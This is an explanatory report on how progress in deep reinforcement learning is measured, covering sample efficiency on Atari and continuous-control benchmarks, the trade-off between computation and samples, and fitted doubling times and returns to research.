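# Measuring algorithmic progress and research returns in deep reinforcement learning

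## What deep reinforcement learning is and what progress in it means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment (a video game, a simulated body, a real robot) and receives a number, the reward, after each action. It has to work out from the rewards which actions were right, though an action may not affect the reward until thousands of actions later. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent stores what it has learned in a neural network with many layers, which lets it work from raw input such as the pixels of a screen.

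Deep reinforcement learning agents need a great deal of practice, but since the first successes on video games in 2013, researchers have found ways to train them with much less. This report covers how fast the algorithms improve and how much improvement a given increase in research produces. Most of the terms needed to discuss these questions can be explained with one Atari game.

### Learning to play Breakout

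In Breakout, an Atari 2600 game, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks and scores by knocking bricks out. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) at DeepMind trained an agent on Breakout and six other games, using an emulator, a program that imitates the console. At every step, the agent saw the screen, picked a joystick action, and received the next screen and the change in score, which served as the reward. It had no access to the game's rules or the console's memory. A single frame does not show which way the ball is moving, so the team gave the agent's neural network the last four frames together.

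The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to raise the sum of future rewards. These rewards are usually discounted, so each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ slightly below one. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away.

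Each step yields one sample, which consists of the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation. Researchers test the agent at intervals and plot its average score against the number of samples so far, which gives a training curve. Mnih and colleagues' training curve for the game Breakout is noisy enough to hide steady progress, because a small change in the network's weights can lead the agent to quite different situations.

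*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) uses curves that plot an algorithm's score against the number of samples it has trained on. If the curve first reaches a chosen threshold score after S samples, the algorithm's sample efficiency is 1/S. An algorithm that reaches the threshold after 50 million frames is twice as sample-efficient, on that game and at that score, as one that takes 100 million. The order may be different on another game or at a higher score.

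### How agents use their samples

The Breakout agent learned by deep Q-learning, and its name, deep Q-network or DQN, now covers a whole family of algorithms. Q(s, a) stands for the discounted reward that an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible from then on. Given the right Q-values, playing well is easy: take the action with the highest one. The right values satisfy the Bellman equation,

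Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

where r is the reward for this step, s′ is the next situation, the maximum runs over the next actions a′, and E is an average over whatever the environment may do. So an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action after it. Breakout has far too many screens for a table of values, and a network has to estimate them. The algorithm computes the right-hand side with an older copy of the network's weights, compares it with the current estimate on the left, and shifts the weights to shrink the squared difference. The agent also has to try things out. It acts entirely at random at the start, and one time in ten after the first million frames.

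DQN keeps the most recent million frames in a memory and makes each update on 32 samples drawn from it at random, a technique called experience replay. Consecutive frames look nearly alike, so drawing at random makes the samples in each update less similar, which steadies the learning. Replay also lets DQN use the same sample in many updates. In the 2015 version of DQN, the usual baseline for later work, each frame was used about eight times on average, according to *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016). *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that performance deteriorated severely when the DeepMind team switched replay off. The number of updates per sample is called the replay ratio, and later researchers raised it greatly. More updates take more computation, so some gains in sample efficiency come with greater use of computing power.

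Replay requires off-policy learning. An on-policy algorithm learns from actions chosen by its current policy, so its old samples become outdated when the policy changes. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular method that adjusts the policy directly, is on-policy. An off-policy algorithm can learn from actions chosen by any policy, including its own earlier versions or a human demonstrator. Q-learning can do this because the Bellman equation uses the value of the best next action, whichever action the agent took next. On-policy learning can also get stuck. Mnih and colleagues give the example of an agent that currently favours moving left, so its samples come mostly from the left-hand side. Dorner found that almost all the gains in sample efficiency up to 2020 came from off-policy algorithms.

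DQN and PPO are both model-free, meaning that the agent learns what to do without learning how the game works. A model-based agent also learns to predict the environment, and can then plan or practise inside its own predictions. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) describes such a system, called SimPLe. Its network predicts the next frame and the reward from the last four frames and the chosen action. The agent plays the real game for 6,400 steps, the network trains on the recording, PPO improves the policy inside the predicted game, and the cycle runs 15 times. Prediction errors accumulate, so the predicted game restarts from a real screen after about 50 steps. In total, the agent takes 15.2 million steps in the predicted game and 102,400 in the real one, and only the real ones count as samples. SimPLe's advantage over plain PPO disappeared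 with more data, and the two performed equally well at 500,000 real steps.

### The test beds

In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) released the software that most of this work runs on. It presents Atari games in a common form, with 18 joystick actions, 60 frames per second and the change in score as reward. They wanted tasks that were varied, interesting to people and written by someone other than the experimenter. They reported results on 55 games. A set of 57 later became standard, usually with 200 million frames of training per game and the median score over all the games as the summary.

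The emulated console has no source of randomness, so an agent can score well by memorizing a sequence of moves. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) recommended "sticky actions", where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of taking the new one. They also found that research groups differed over whether a game ends when the agent loses one life or all of them, how to count training data and how to summarize scores. Groups often compared results without accounting for these differences.

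Atari 100k, a benchmark from the SimPLe experiments, tests how well an agent learns from very little data. The agent gets 100,000 steps on each of 26 games. Kaiser and colleagues kept only the games on which either SimPLe or Rainbow, a DQN with six improvements, did better than random play within those 100,000 steps. Progress on the benchmark may therefore not carry over to the games they left out.

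In continuous control, the agent moves a simulated body, such as a walker or a running "half-cheetah", and its action is a set of continuous quantities, such as the forces at the joints, instead of a joystick direction. Dorner treats two versions separately. In one, which uses tasks from the rllab benchmark, the agent receives the simulator's own state variables. In the other, which uses the DeepMind Control Suite of 2018, it receives only images and needs many more samples, because it has to learn to extract the state from the pixels before it can learn to move. The thresholds are raw points, such as 2,000 on HalfCheetah or 400 on Walker Walk, with no human player for comparison.

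### Scores and units

Points in Breakout and points in Space Invaders have nothing in common, so Atari researchers rescale them. The human-normalized score is

100% × (agent − random) / (human − random)

and puts random play at 0% and a reference human at 100%. In the 2013 experiments random play scored 1.2 on Breakout, an expert human 31 and DQN 168. That gives 166.8 / 29.8, or about 560%.

The rescaling exaggerates differences between agents when the human score is close to the random one. In Double Dunk, a basketball game, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) lists −16 points for random play and −14.4 for the human. Because the gap is only 1.6 points, an agent that scored −6.4 was rated at 600%, and DQN, which scored −21.6, was rated at −350%. Results also depend on how a test game begins. Some researchers start with a random number of idle moves, while others start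 the agent from positions in a human's game. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives results for DQN under both protocols. On Breakout, DQN scores 1,327% after idle moves and 1,149% from human positions. On Alien the score falls from 43% to 7%, while on Assault it rises from 246% to 685%. A record that mixes the two protocols could therefore show progress or decline when the algorithm has not changed.

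Units of experience cause similar confusion. Atari agents usually choose an action on every fourth frame and repeat it in between, so one agent step covers four frames. This number is a convention that some papers depart from. Bellemare and colleagues used five, and Mnih and colleagues used three for Space Invaders because the blinking lasers became invisible at four. Machado and colleagues advise counting all frames, including skipped ones. At four frames per step and 60 frames per second, the budgets convert as follows.

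| Budget per game | Frames | Agent steps | Time of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari 100k | 400,000 | 100,000 | 1.9 hours |
| Usual full Atari budget | 200 million | 50 million | 926 hours (38.6 days) |
| Largest run in Dorner's survey | 90 billion | 22.5 billion | 47.6 years |

The 200 million frames amount to 38.6 days of play. Dorner's paper gives the figure as 38.6 hours, but its own figure of 47.6 years for 450 times as many frames confirms that the unit should be days. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* gives about 924 hours per game, almost 500 times the two hours of practice that the human reference player had. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) gives a consistent total of 5.2 years for DQN's 49 games.

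Comparing a count in steps with a count in frames introduces a spurious factor of four, or two doublings. At the doubling times of 10 to 18 months that Dorner estimated for Atari, this error amounts to 20 to 36 months of apparent progress.

The amount an agent plays is also different from the time its training takes. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* describes an implementation of DQN that cuts a 200-million-frame run from 25 hours to 9 on a single graphics card. This does not improve sample efficiency, because the agent needs as many samples as before.

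### Why forecasters ask

Samples from a simulator cost almost nothing. At the emulator's top speed of 6,000 frames per second, 200 million frames take a little over nine hours, and Dorner cites a price of $25 for a billion frames in another simulator. Robots have to collect samples in real time, and they can break while doing so. Where nobody can build a good simulator, the number of samples needed may determine whether training is affordable. Dorner therefore recommends sample efficiency as a measure for people who study automation and employment or the misuse of AI. The argument weakens if simulators improve or if skills learned in them transfer better to real machines, and Dorner's study measured neither trend.

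Returns to research matter because they could determine whether progress speeds up once AI systems take over the work of improving AI software. Better software would then amount to more research input, which would produce better software again. In *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, the outcome depends on the returns to research, r, defined as the number of times efficiency doubles in the long run for each doubling of research input. Progress speeds up even on a fixed stock of computers if r is above one, and slows down if r is below one. The argument assumes that thinking is the only input, although experiments also need computing power. It also concerns how much research a system can do with a given amount of computing power. Learning Breakout from fewer samples does not make an agent able to do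 more research with the same computing power, so Epoch AI warns that the threshold of one does not strictly apply to sample efficiency.

The two questions were first studied separately. Grace (2013) examined progress in six domains and, for several problems, including chess, Go and physics simulation, attributed about half of it to better hardware. Hernandez and Brown (2020) held performance on an image-recognition test fixed at the level of AlexNet, a 2012 neural network, and found that the computation needed to train a network to that level halved every 16 months. Dorner (2021) applied the same method to reinforcement learning but counted samples instead of computation. The work on returns comes from economics, where Bloom and colleagues (2020) compared growth in productivity with growth in research effort. Their r for the whole United States economy was about 0.32, so doubling productivity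 takes roughly three doublings of research effort. Epoch AI combined the two approaches by comparing Dorner's growth rate with the number of authors publishing on reinforcement learning.

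## Choosing what to measure

To compare algorithms from different years, researchers can hold either the score or the number of samples fixed and track the other, or they can compare how much computing power or time training takes. The same algorithms can show fast progress on one measure and none on another. There are six main measures to choose from.

| Measure | What it compares | What speaks for it |
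|---|---|---|
| Samples to a threshold | Samples needed to reach a fixed score | A ratio of samples means the same on every task |
| Score at a fixed sample budget | Scores after the same number of samples | Every algorithm gets a value, even one that never reaches the threshold |
| Computing power to a threshold | Arithmetic operations needed to reach a fixed score | It is close to the real cost of training in a simulator |
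| Wall-clock time | Hours from the start of training to the end | It limits how many experiments researchers can run |
| Final score | Best score with any amount of samples and computing power | It shows what is possible at all |
| Frontier of samples against score | Best score at every sample budget | It separates progress at small budgets from progress at large ones |

### Fixing the score or fixing the budget

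Sample efficiency is 1/S, where S is the number of samples an algorithm needs to reach a fixed score. Dorner chose to fix the score because a ratio of samples is easy to interpret. An agent that needs twice as many samples to reach the same score needs twice as much experience, whatever the task. A ratio of scores is harder to interpret, because going from 100 to 200 points may take a small refinement in one game and a new skill in another.

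*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) makes the same case for machine learning in general. Computer scientists already judge sorting algorithms by how much computation they need to get the same result. Gains in performance are harder to compare. In image recognition, a rise in accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% is far more impressive than one from 89% to 94%, though both are five points, because the first cuts the error rate by a factor of about 500 and the second cuts it by less than half.

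A fixed threshold can only measure gains at scores that an earlier algorithm had already reached. Hernandez and Brown suggest that a scaled-up DQN might have needed 1,000 times as much computation as AlphaGo, or more, to play Go as well. Nobody ran that experiment, so efficiency trends don't include the gain. Hernandez and Brown conclude that their method probably understates progress.

A fixed sample budget, as in Atari 100k, suits cases where samples are the scarce resource, such as training a robot that can practise for only a week. It also requires just one number from each paper instead of a whole training curve. But the result is a score, and scores are hard to interpret.

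A better scale can reduce that problem. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents on two games with computer-generated levels, Starpilot and Craftax. Average reward rose too unevenly with computing power to extrapolate, so they adapted the Elo rating used in chess. All agents play the same levels, and in each pair, the agent with the higher reward on a level wins it. A statistical model converts the win rates into ratings, with random play at zero. With each tenfold increase in computing power, the best rating rose by a steady 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, and these trends predicted results with up to 100 times as much computing power. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 241 points means winning about 80% of the time. Researchers studying past progress can't compute these ratings from published training curves,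 because the agents have to play the same levels.

### When the threshold reverses the ranking

Suppose that algorithm A reaches a human-normalized score of 50% after 10 million frames and 100% after 200 million, while algorithm B reaches 50% after 20 million frames and 100% after 50 million. A is twice as sample-efficient as B if the threshold is 50%, but B is four times as sample-efficient as A if it is 100%.

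The choice of target score affects a trend just as much. If B came out a year after A, the record for reaching 50% would not change, but sample efficiency at 100% would quadruple in that year. Comparing scores at a fixed budget has the same problem, because A leads at 10 million frames and B leads at 50 million. If both scores rise linearly with the logarithm of frames, the curves cross at about 27 million frames and a score of 67%.

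In Dorner's estimates, the rate of progress depends heavily on the score threshold. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, sample efficiency doubled every 24 months at a threshold of 1,000 points but every 8 months at 3,000. On Cheetah Run, learned from images, the doubling time instead rose from 4 months at 400 points to 9 months at 800. So a forecaster cannot correct for the choice of threshold by assuming that high thresholds always exaggerate progress or always understate it.

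The shape of the training curve matters too. Most Atari agents improve quickly at first and then level off, while LASER, an agent from 2019, improved almost in a straight line. It scored well at 200 million frames but did not beat the record for fewest samples needed to reach the lower scores that Dorner used as thresholds.

Plotting the whole frontier avoids the need to choose one threshold. Dorner did this for Atari, with frames on one axis and the best median score on the other. The frontier barely moved in 2016. In 2018 it extended towards very large budgets, as researchers began to collect experience with many copies of an agent in parallel. In 2019 it also improved at small budgets, mainly because researchers retuned Rainbow, and in 2020 only the small-budget end moved. A single doubling time would not show these differences between years and budgets. However, a frontier needs results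 at many budgets, and these are not always comparable. Below 10 million frames, for example, Dorner had to use medians over 26 games instead of 57.

### Small budgets and large ones

Korkmaz (2026) argues in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* that work on Atari 100k has been misled for years by the common assumption that an algorithm that leads with plenty of data will also lead with little. Researchers who proposed new algorithms for small amounts of data usually compared them with versions of Rainbow, which was designed for 200 million frames. Rainbow is distributional, which means that it estimates the probabilities of the different rewards that may follow an action, instead of only the average reward. This takes a more complex model, which can need more data.

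Korkmaz trained seven algorithms from the DQN family at both budgets. One was the 2016 dueling network, which estimates how good a situation is separately from how much each action adds. Its median human-normalized score after 100,000 steps was 23%. Three distributional algorithms, the type that leads at 200 million frames, had medians of 9% (C51), 8% (QR-DQN) and 5% (IQN).

The choice of baseline changes how large some published gains look. DrQ, an algorithm for limited training data, adds slightly altered copies of the screen images to the training of a dueling network. Its designers reported a score 82% higher than that of a Rainbow version tuned for little data. Korkmaz found that DrQ's score is only 11% higher than the plain dueling network's, and that the dueling network scores 15% higher than a later reimplementation of DrQ.

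Korkmaz also gives a theoretical reason why rankings can reverse. It applies to a simplified setting in which the agent estimates values as a weighted sum of d features. Leaving out constants and logarithms, earlier theory puts the total reward that the agent loses over K episodes, compared with perfect play, at

loss ≈ H · (d · √K + √d · I · K)

where H is the length of an episode and I is the error that remains even with the best possible weights. The first term is the cost of learning the weights, and the second is the cost of using a model that is too simple. A small model has few weights to learn but a large remaining error. Take a small model with d = 10 and I = 0.1 and a large one with d = 100 and I = 0.001. Per step of episode length, the small model loses about 4,200 after 10,000 episodes and the large one 10,100. After a million episodes, the small model has lost 326,000 and the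 large one 110,000.

The theorem proves that reversals are possible, but it concerns worst-case environments and models much simpler than deep networks, so it does not show how common reversals are. The experimental ranking also depends on how the scores are summarized. Ranked by mean instead of median, Double DQN (32%) and C51 (31%) beat the dueling network (29%). Korkmaz also ran the algorithms with DrQ's settings, which may favour the dueling network because DrQ is built on one. Even so, the results are a good reason not to treat trends on Atari 100k and at 200 million frames as one series.

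### Final scores, frames and hours

Record final scores reflect both better methods and greater use of resources. In Dorner's data, the largest Atari training runs grew from 200 million frames per game in 2015 to 90 billion in 2020, doubling about every seven months. The record median score doubled every 12 months with no limit on frames, but every 23 months when frames were limited to 200 million. Over four years, that is a 16-fold rise compared with about a fourfold rise.

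Dorner infers from the difference that roughly half of the progress came from using more samples, and the rest from better algorithms and more computation per sample. This split is rough because the trend lines are based on few records. The two halves are also hard to separate, because more frames help only an algorithm that can use them. Training DQN on 90 billion frames at its original speed would have taken almost 12 years, and its score might not have improved at all.

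Over the same period, training time fell. DQN took 9.5 days to train on 200 million frames. Two agents from 2018, Ape-X and R2D2, took five days each for 22.8 billion and 37.5 billion frames. MuZero, a 2019 agent that plans with a learned model of the game, processed 20 billion frames in 12 hours, 1,900 times as many frames per second as DQN. Much of this speedup came from hardware. Ape-X and R2D2 used hundreds of processor cores alongside a graphics card, and MuZero used tens of Google's specialized chips for neural networks.

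MuZero took one-nineteenth as long to train as DQN but used 100 times as many frames. Its sample efficiency depends on how many frames it needed to match DQN's score, which neither number measures. A version of MuZero limited to 200 million frames reached a median score of 731%, but Dorner could not obtain its training curve and so left it out of the trend.

Wall-clock time is therefore a poor measure of algorithmic progress. It still matters to researchers, because an experiment that takes 12 hours can be repeated far more often than one that takes nine days.

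### Computing power to a threshold

Counting arithmetic operations removes the effect of faster chips. Hernandez and Brown used this measure mainly for image recognition, but they also included two cases from reinforcement learning.

In the first case, Go, AlphaZero's full training run used 4.4 times less computation than that of its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero also matched AlphaGo Zero's strength after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps. Efficiency therefore improved by a factor of 4.4 × 700,000 / 390,000, or about 8, in roughly a year, which is a doubling time of four months.

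The second case is Dota 2, a team battle game. OpenAI trained its agent, OpenAI Five, for ten months, repeatedly changing the network. It then trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final design. Two months after OpenAI Five's match, Rerun reached the same skill with a fifth of the computation, which gives a doubling time of 25 days for training efficiency.

These doubling times are much shorter than the 16 months for image recognition, but they are weak evidence of a trend. Each compares two systems from a single group over a short period, and Hernandez and Brown warn against comparing them with the image recognition results. In the Dota case, the game's publisher also changed the rules about every two weeks during the original training, which increased the compute it needed by an unknown amount. Part of the fivefold gain came from knowing the final design and rules at the start.

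Computing power and samples are linked by a simple identity, which Zheng and colleagues write as

C = M · D

where C is the total computation, D is the number of frames and M is the computation per frame. If a new algorithm needs half as many frames but four times as much computation for each, its sample efficiency has doubled and its computing cost has doubled as well. The two measures then disagree about whether there has been progress.

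### How computing power buys sample efficiency

The two main ways to increase an off-policy agent's computation per sample are to make more updates on the samples it has, which raises the replay ratio, and to use a larger network. Two studies from 2025 measured how many samples each option saves.

Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, varied the replay ratio, σ, on simulated control tasks. The number of samples needed to reach a fixed score followed

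D(σ) ≈ D_min + (β / σ)^α

where α and β are fitted constants. More updates reduce the need for data, but never below the floor D_min, because an agent can learn only so much from a given amount of experience. The computation needed is

C(σ) ≈ 10 · N · B(σ) · σ · D(σ)

where N is the number of weights in the network and B is the number of samples in each update. B has to shrink as σ rises, because repeated training on the same samples leads to overfitting, in which the network fits its stored samples well and new situations badly. The learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, has to shrink too.

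The fitted constants show how much eight times as many updates per sample would help. One set of fits covers soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used off-policy method, on four OpenAI Gym tasks, including HalfCheetah. The other covers BRO, a newer method with a larger network, on the DeepMind Control Suite.

| | OpenAI Gym (SAC) | Control Suite (BRO) |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted samples needed | D_min · (1 + (σ/4.02)^−0.69) | D_min · (1 + (σ/0.45)^−0.74) |
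| One update per sample | 3.61 · D_min | 1.55 · D_min |
| Eight updates per sample | 1.62 · D_min | 1.12 · D_min |
| Saving in samples | 55% | 28% |
| Increase in total computation | 1.8 times | 2.2 times |

On the Gym tasks, sample efficiency more than doubles without any new algorithm. Dorner's average doubling time for tasks of this kind was 11 months, so changing one setting could look like about a year of progress. Because of the floor, extra updates can improve sample efficiency at most 3.6-fold on the Gym tasks and 1.55-fold on the Control Suite, starting from one update per sample.

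Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, added the size of the network, N:

D(σ, N) ≈ D_min + (a / σ)^α + (b / N)^β

Total computation is proportional to σ · N · D, the product of the replay ratio, the network size and the amount of data. The amount of data needed includes one term that shrinks as the replay ratio rises and another that shrinks as the network grows. Because these terms are added together, the second stays large for a small network however many updates the agent makes. For the same computing budget, raising only the replay ratio took 26% more data than the best mix of the two, and enlarging only the network took 11% more. Fu and colleagues suggest mainly enlarging the network, with a mild increase in the replay ratio. The options also differ in running time, because updates have to run one after another, while a larger network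 mostly adds work that a chip can do in parallel.

Larger networks help partly because the agent's own network supplies the target values for its updates. A small network cannot represent different situations separately, so an update for one situation distorts its estimates for others, which makes the next targets worse. Fu and colleagues tested this by training a second network only to copy the main network's targets. When the main network was small, the second network had large errors on new samples, regardless of its own size.

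*Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), by Schwarzer, Obando Ceron and colleagues, introduces BBF, an agent for Atari 100k with a larger network and a high replay ratio. BBF reaches a better-than-human overall score after about six hours on one graphics card. Almost all of that time goes into training the network, since the emulator can produce the benchmark's 400,000 frames in little more than a minute. They also tested BBF at replay ratios of 2 and 8, because many users would not want to spend the extra compute on the higher one. At each ratio, BBF beat an earlier agent, SR-SPR, by about 0.45 on a scale where human play is 1. Extra updates therefore cannot explain the margin, though the larger network may explain part of it.

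Dorner found no strong link between network size and sample efficiency in the results up to 2020. The DQN variants that dominated the Atari record all used networks of the same size. Some did more computation per sample, but usually far less than the 32-fold increase in one retuned version of Rainbow. Computing power explains much more of the sample efficiency of later agents such as BBF. If algorithmic progress means improvement with computing power held fixed, a record of sample efficiency has to include the replay ratio and network size, or at least the total computation.

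The fitted relations could correct for these differences only within limits. Fu and colleagues' formula was off by 10% on average for the settings used to fit it and by 18% for settings outside that range. Both studies cover simulated bodies, not Atari. In Craftax, Zheng and colleagues found that the best network size did not always grow with the computing budget, and they doubt that every environment has a scaling law.

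How much computation is worth using to save a sample depends on the resources needed to collect that sample. Rybkin and colleagues combine the two in a single total, F = C + δ · D, where C is computation, D is the number of samples, and δ is the amount of computation treated as equivalent to one sample. For a robot that learns in real time, δ is high, so the number of samples needed to reach a performance threshold accounts for nearly all of F. In a fast simulator, δ is close to zero, and the computation needed to reach the threshold is the better measure.

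## Building a record from published results

To measure how fast sample efficiency was improving, Dorner read sample counts off the training curves in papers published before mid-August 2020. Rerunning the algorithms would have given cleaner numbers, but deep reinforcement learning results are hard to reproduce, and the survey covered dozens of algorithms. Epoch AI later used one of the survey's growth rates, a doubling of sample efficiency every 11 months, to estimate returns to research. Checking or extending that figure requires finding the papers, reading the curves, identifying the record-setting results and fitting a trend.

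### From papers to sample counts

Dorner started with papers already known in the field, then searched Google Scholar for work citing the source of each benchmark. Dorner took the 30 most relevant results for all years, plus the top 30 since 2019 and the top 30 since 2020, because recent papers have had little time to collect citations. Whenever a paper on the list quoted comparable results from another paper, Dorner added that paper too, and continued until no new ones turned up.

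Atari results had to be median human-normalized scores over the 57 games, from agents that learn from the screen and were tested with up to 30 idle moves at the start of each game. About two dozen algorithms had a final score of this kind, but only 13 had a usable training curve. Seven of the 13 curves come from plots in a single paper, *Rainbow* (2017), which introduced the agent of that name.

Curves from different papers do not always show the same quantity. *Sample Efficient Actor-Critic with Experience Replay* (2016) averages each score over the last million frames and plots the highest median so far, so the curve cannot fall. Dorner left this paper's agent, ACER, out of the series because the axes were unclear and the paper did not explain what counted as a step.

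An algorithm's date is the date of the first preprint containing the result, even if the curve comes from a later paper. DQN's curve, printed in 2017, is therefore dated February 2015. If the plot was coarse, Dorner interpolated the point where the curve crossed the threshold. If the axis showed episodes, Dorner multiplied by the standard episode length of 1,000 steps, which overstates the number of steps when episodes end early.

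Some of these choices hardly affect the results. SLAC, an algorithm for continuous control, may have used 10,000 steps of preliminary training that its early plots left out. Adding those steps changed the doubling times by at most 0.3 months.

A more serious problem is that Dorner had to drop curves that were too coarse near zero samples. On HalfCheetah, with a threshold of 2,000 points, this removed three algorithms. This tends to exclude the fastest learners, because they pass the threshold so early that the curve is hard to read there, and so it makes progress look too slow. Dorner marks the thresholds at which an excluded result might have set a record.

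### One doubling time by hand

The record on a given date is the smallest number of samples with which any algorithm published by then had reached the threshold. If sample efficiency grows exponentially, the logarithm of the record falls along a straight line:

log₂ S(t) = c − t / d

Here S is the record, t is the time in months, c is a constant and d is the doubling time. Two dated counts are enough to work out d:

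d = (t₂ − t₁) / log₂(S₁ / S₂)

DQN's result, published in February 2015, took 200 million frames per game. *Rainbow*, published in October 2017, reports that its agent matched DQN's final median score after 7 million frames. Sample efficiency therefore rose by a factor of 28.6, or 4.84 doublings, in the 32 months between the two papers, which gives a doubling time of 6.6 months.

Dorner's estimate for the same threshold is 11 months. Most of the difference comes from the two years after October 2017, when the record improved much more slowly. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Shared Experience Replay* (Schmitt, Hessel and Simonyan, 2019) presented LASER, the last agent in the Atari series, in a version dated November 2019. If the record had stayed at 7 million frames until then, the same 4.84 doublings would have taken 57 months, or 11.8 months each. The record improved again in 2018, so the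 actual average over the whole period is somewhat shorter.

### Three ways to fit the trend

How much a period without new records should count depends on the method of fitting. Dorner tried three.

The main results use every publication. Each paper adds one point at its publication date and at the level of the record on that date, whether or not the paper improved the record. Periods of stagnation therefore affect the results, as long as researchers kept publishing. The drawback is that the results also depend on the exact dates of papers that did not improve the record.

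A records-only fit uses only the papers that improved the record, so it ignores any stagnation after the last improvement and gives a single outlier more influence. A continuous-time fit treats the record as level until the next improvement and fits the line to every moment up to an end date. It does not depend on when unsuccessful papers came out, but someone has to choose the end date.

The table gives the doubling times in months. For continuous control it shows the average over all combinations of task and score, with the range in brackets.

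| Threshold | Every publication | Records only | Continuous, to November 2019 | Continuous, to August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, DQN's score | 10.8 | 8.2 | 10.4 | 12.2 |
| Atari, Double DQN's score | 9.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Atari, Dueling DQN's score | 15.4 | 14.0 | 13.8 | 17.0 |
| Atari, C51's score | 17.8 | 1.2 | 25.6 | 42.6 |
| Control from simulator state (10 combinations) | 11.3 (4.8–24.0) | 9.5 (4.2–19.3) | – | 11.2 (6.1–20.3) |
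| Control from images (12 combinations) | 4.8 (3.7–9.2) | 4.5 (3.6–7.5) | – | 4.3 (3.2–8.0) |

Rounded to whole months, the main Atari estimates are 11, 10, 15 and 18. The averages for control tasks are 11 months from simulator state and 5 months from images. The image-based figure is less reliable because the DeepMind Control Suite only appeared in 2018, which leaves less than three years of data.

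The choice of task and threshold usually matters more than the choice of fit, except at C51's score. On Atari, progress is slower at the two higher thresholds. In control from simulator state, progress is faster at the higher thresholds on all five tasks, with an average doubling time of 8.5 months, compared with 14 months at the lower thresholds.

The fits disagree most when the record changed only once or twice, early in the period. At C51's score, the record changed once in three years. C51 came out in July 2017, and eleven weeks later *Rainbow* reported that its new agent had passed the final score of every earlier agent in its comparison, including C51, within 44 million frames. Going from 200 million to 44 million frames is 2.2 doublings in 2.5 months, or 1.2 months per doubling, which matches the records-only estimate in the table. That rate would imply a thousandfold improvement every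 year.

A short calculation also explains the continuous-time estimates. Suppose the record improves by h doublings after a months and then stays the same until month T. The least-squares line through this single step has the doubling time

d = T³ / (6 · h · a · (T − a))

With h = 2.2 and a = 2.5, the formula gives a doubling time of 26 months if the data end in November 2019 (T = 27.9) and 44 months if they end in August 2020 (T = 36.7). Dorner's estimates are 25.6 and 42.6 months. When T is much larger than a, the doubling time grows roughly with the square of T, so nine more months without a record raised it by two thirds.

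One later result shows how unstable the records-only fit is. Schmidt and Schmied (2021), in *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow*, came close to the original Rainbow's median score with about 10 million frames, a twentieth of the data, which should be enough to pass C51's lower score. Adding this record to the C51 series, dated November 2021, changes the records-only doubling time from 1.2 months to about 15. Removing the original Rainbow then leaves two records 52 months and 4.3 doublings apart, which lowers the estimate to 12 months.

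A weak early result can distort the continuous-time fit in the opposite direction. In the image-based tasks, the first result came from D4PG, which learned slowly. D4PG is one point among several in the other two fits, but in the continuous-time fit it counts for as long as its record stood. This makes the fitted line start higher and fall more steeply, and the continuous-time fit gives the shortest doubling time for most of these tasks.

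With so few records, it makes sense to report all three fits and the number of times the record changed. If the fits agree, as they do for HalfCheetah at 2,000 points (8.8, 8.1 and 8.3 months), the fitting method is not the main source of uncertainty. If they differ by a factor of 20 or more, the data do not support any doubling time.

### Does the rate stay constant?

All three fits assume that efficiency grows at a constant rate, but it cannot do so for long. On Walker Walk, Dorner's trend implies that within six and a half years an agent could reach 400 points after a single sample, which is almost certainly impossible.

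Another approach is to model the size of each improvement and the time between improvements separately. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, did this for records in speedrunning, where people try to finish a video game as fast as possible, and modelled the size of improvements on machine-learning benchmarks. For the benchmarks they used

log(size of improvement t) = α + β · log(t) + noise

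where t = 1 for the first improvement, t = 2 for the second, and so on. They measured size on a logarithmic scale of the odds of an error. The average β was −0.57, which makes a typical tenth improvement about 27% as large as the first.

The benchmark with the most improvements in Erdil and Sevilla's data had only 13, so fitting each benchmark separately would give poor estimates. They instead assumed that each benchmark's α and β come from a common distribution, so the estimates for a short series also draw on data from the others. They tested this pooling on speedrunning, where the series are longer. When the models were fitted to only the first three records of each series, pooling reduced the average forecast error from 3.54% to 3.29%. With 30 records, it no longer helped.

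Dorner fitted 26 short series one at a time, and pooling them might make the estimates more stable. However, Erdil and Sevilla's finding that improvements shrink may not apply to the number of samples needed to reach a threshold, because they studied error rates. Smaller improvements also need not mean slower progress if they arrive more often.

### Uneven progress on Atari

The Atari record improved quickly in 2015, but C51 was only slightly better than Dueling DQN, which came out more than a year and a half earlier. Dorner suggests that researchers had used up the easy improvements by 2016 and needed a new idea to find more.

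In 2017, C51 introduced the distributional approach to the Atari benchmarks, QR-DQN refined it, and Rainbow combined it with other improvements. After mid-2018, the leading agents either dropped the distributional approach or moved away from Q-learning.

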